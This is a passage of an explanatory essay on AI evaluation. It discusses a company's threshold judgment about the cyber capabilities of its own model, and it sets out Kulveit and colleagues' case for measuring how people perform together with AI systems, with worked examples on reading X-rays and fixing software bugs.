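One justified alarm doesn't show that the policy strikes the right balance. Precautions have drawbacks, and OpenAI itself wants capable models to help defenders find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI is also judging its own product, and a company may have commercial reasons to play down a model's dangers or advertise its power. The phrase "cannot rule out" also doesn't mean that Astra matches the best human hackers. The Critical threshold includes no comparison with human performance, so a headline that made one would be wrong.

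The contrast with medicine is also smaller than the calculation suggests. Waiting can harm patients too, particularly at a clinic where nobody can read an X-ray. Medical regulators can act before harm is proven, for example by suspending a drug while they investigate a suspected side effect.

### Testing people and AI together

Another objection is that researchers focus too much on whether AI beats people. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of AI alone against people alone encourage developers to build replacements for workers. They would rather measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI system. This would reward abilities that most benchmarks ignore, such as asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty and helping the user learn.

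Part of this argument is about what kind of AI people should want, which no comparison study can settle. But it is also practical, because the most accurate system is not always the best partner. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that greater accuracy can make a human-AI team less effective if it becomes harder for people to predict the system's errors.

For example, one classifier might be right on 95% of X-rays, with errors that nobody can anticipate. Another might be right on only 90%, but with all its errors on blurred images, which make up the other 10%. If a radiologist reads the blurred images herself and gets 80% of them right, she and the second classifier will together be right on 98% of all X-rays. She can't improve on the first classifier in this way because she doesn't know which of its answers to check.

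Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real bug reports from public software projects. They would divide the work between four conditions: developers alone, AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two working at different times. Researchers would record how many bugs were fixed in each condition, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers' unaided skills before and after.

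Such experiments are slow and expensive, and the results depend on how good the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose screening systems with ordinary benchmarks, then testing them with AI models that imitate users, and finally testing the systems closest to release with real people. The stage with simulated users looks the least reliable. Kulveit and colleagues concede that simulated users probably show too little fatigue and bias, and in the trial of medical chatbots, simulated patients got better results than real participants did.

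They don't want to abolish tests of AI alone, and they accept that self-driving cars need them. Passengers in a driverless car need to know whether it is at least as safe as one with a competent driver. How well the car would work with a person at the wheel doesn't matter for most of the journey, although it may matter to a remote operator who has to take over. The same applies to an AI agent that works overnight without supervision.

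A direct comparison can also show whether the person contributes anything. Suppose developers alone fix 60% of a set of bugs, developers with AI fix 75%, and AI alone fixes 80%. A trial that only compared developers with and without AI would show a gain of 15 percentage points, but not that AI did better alone. A company might still keep developers involved, perhaps because they prevent rare but disastrous mistakes, but it would have to test whether they do.

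Dangerous abilities need to be tested both with the AI alone and with people using it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that testing AI alone greatly underestimates the risk of misuse, because the danger comes from a person using the model. Testing AI alone can also overestimate the risk. In virology, models scored high on written questions but did not give novices a clear advantage in the laboratory. Tests with people are therefore essential for judging what a malicious user could do with a model. But they can't show whether a model has reached OpenAI's threshold for finding and exploiting flaws without human help, so OpenAI has to test the model alone for that.
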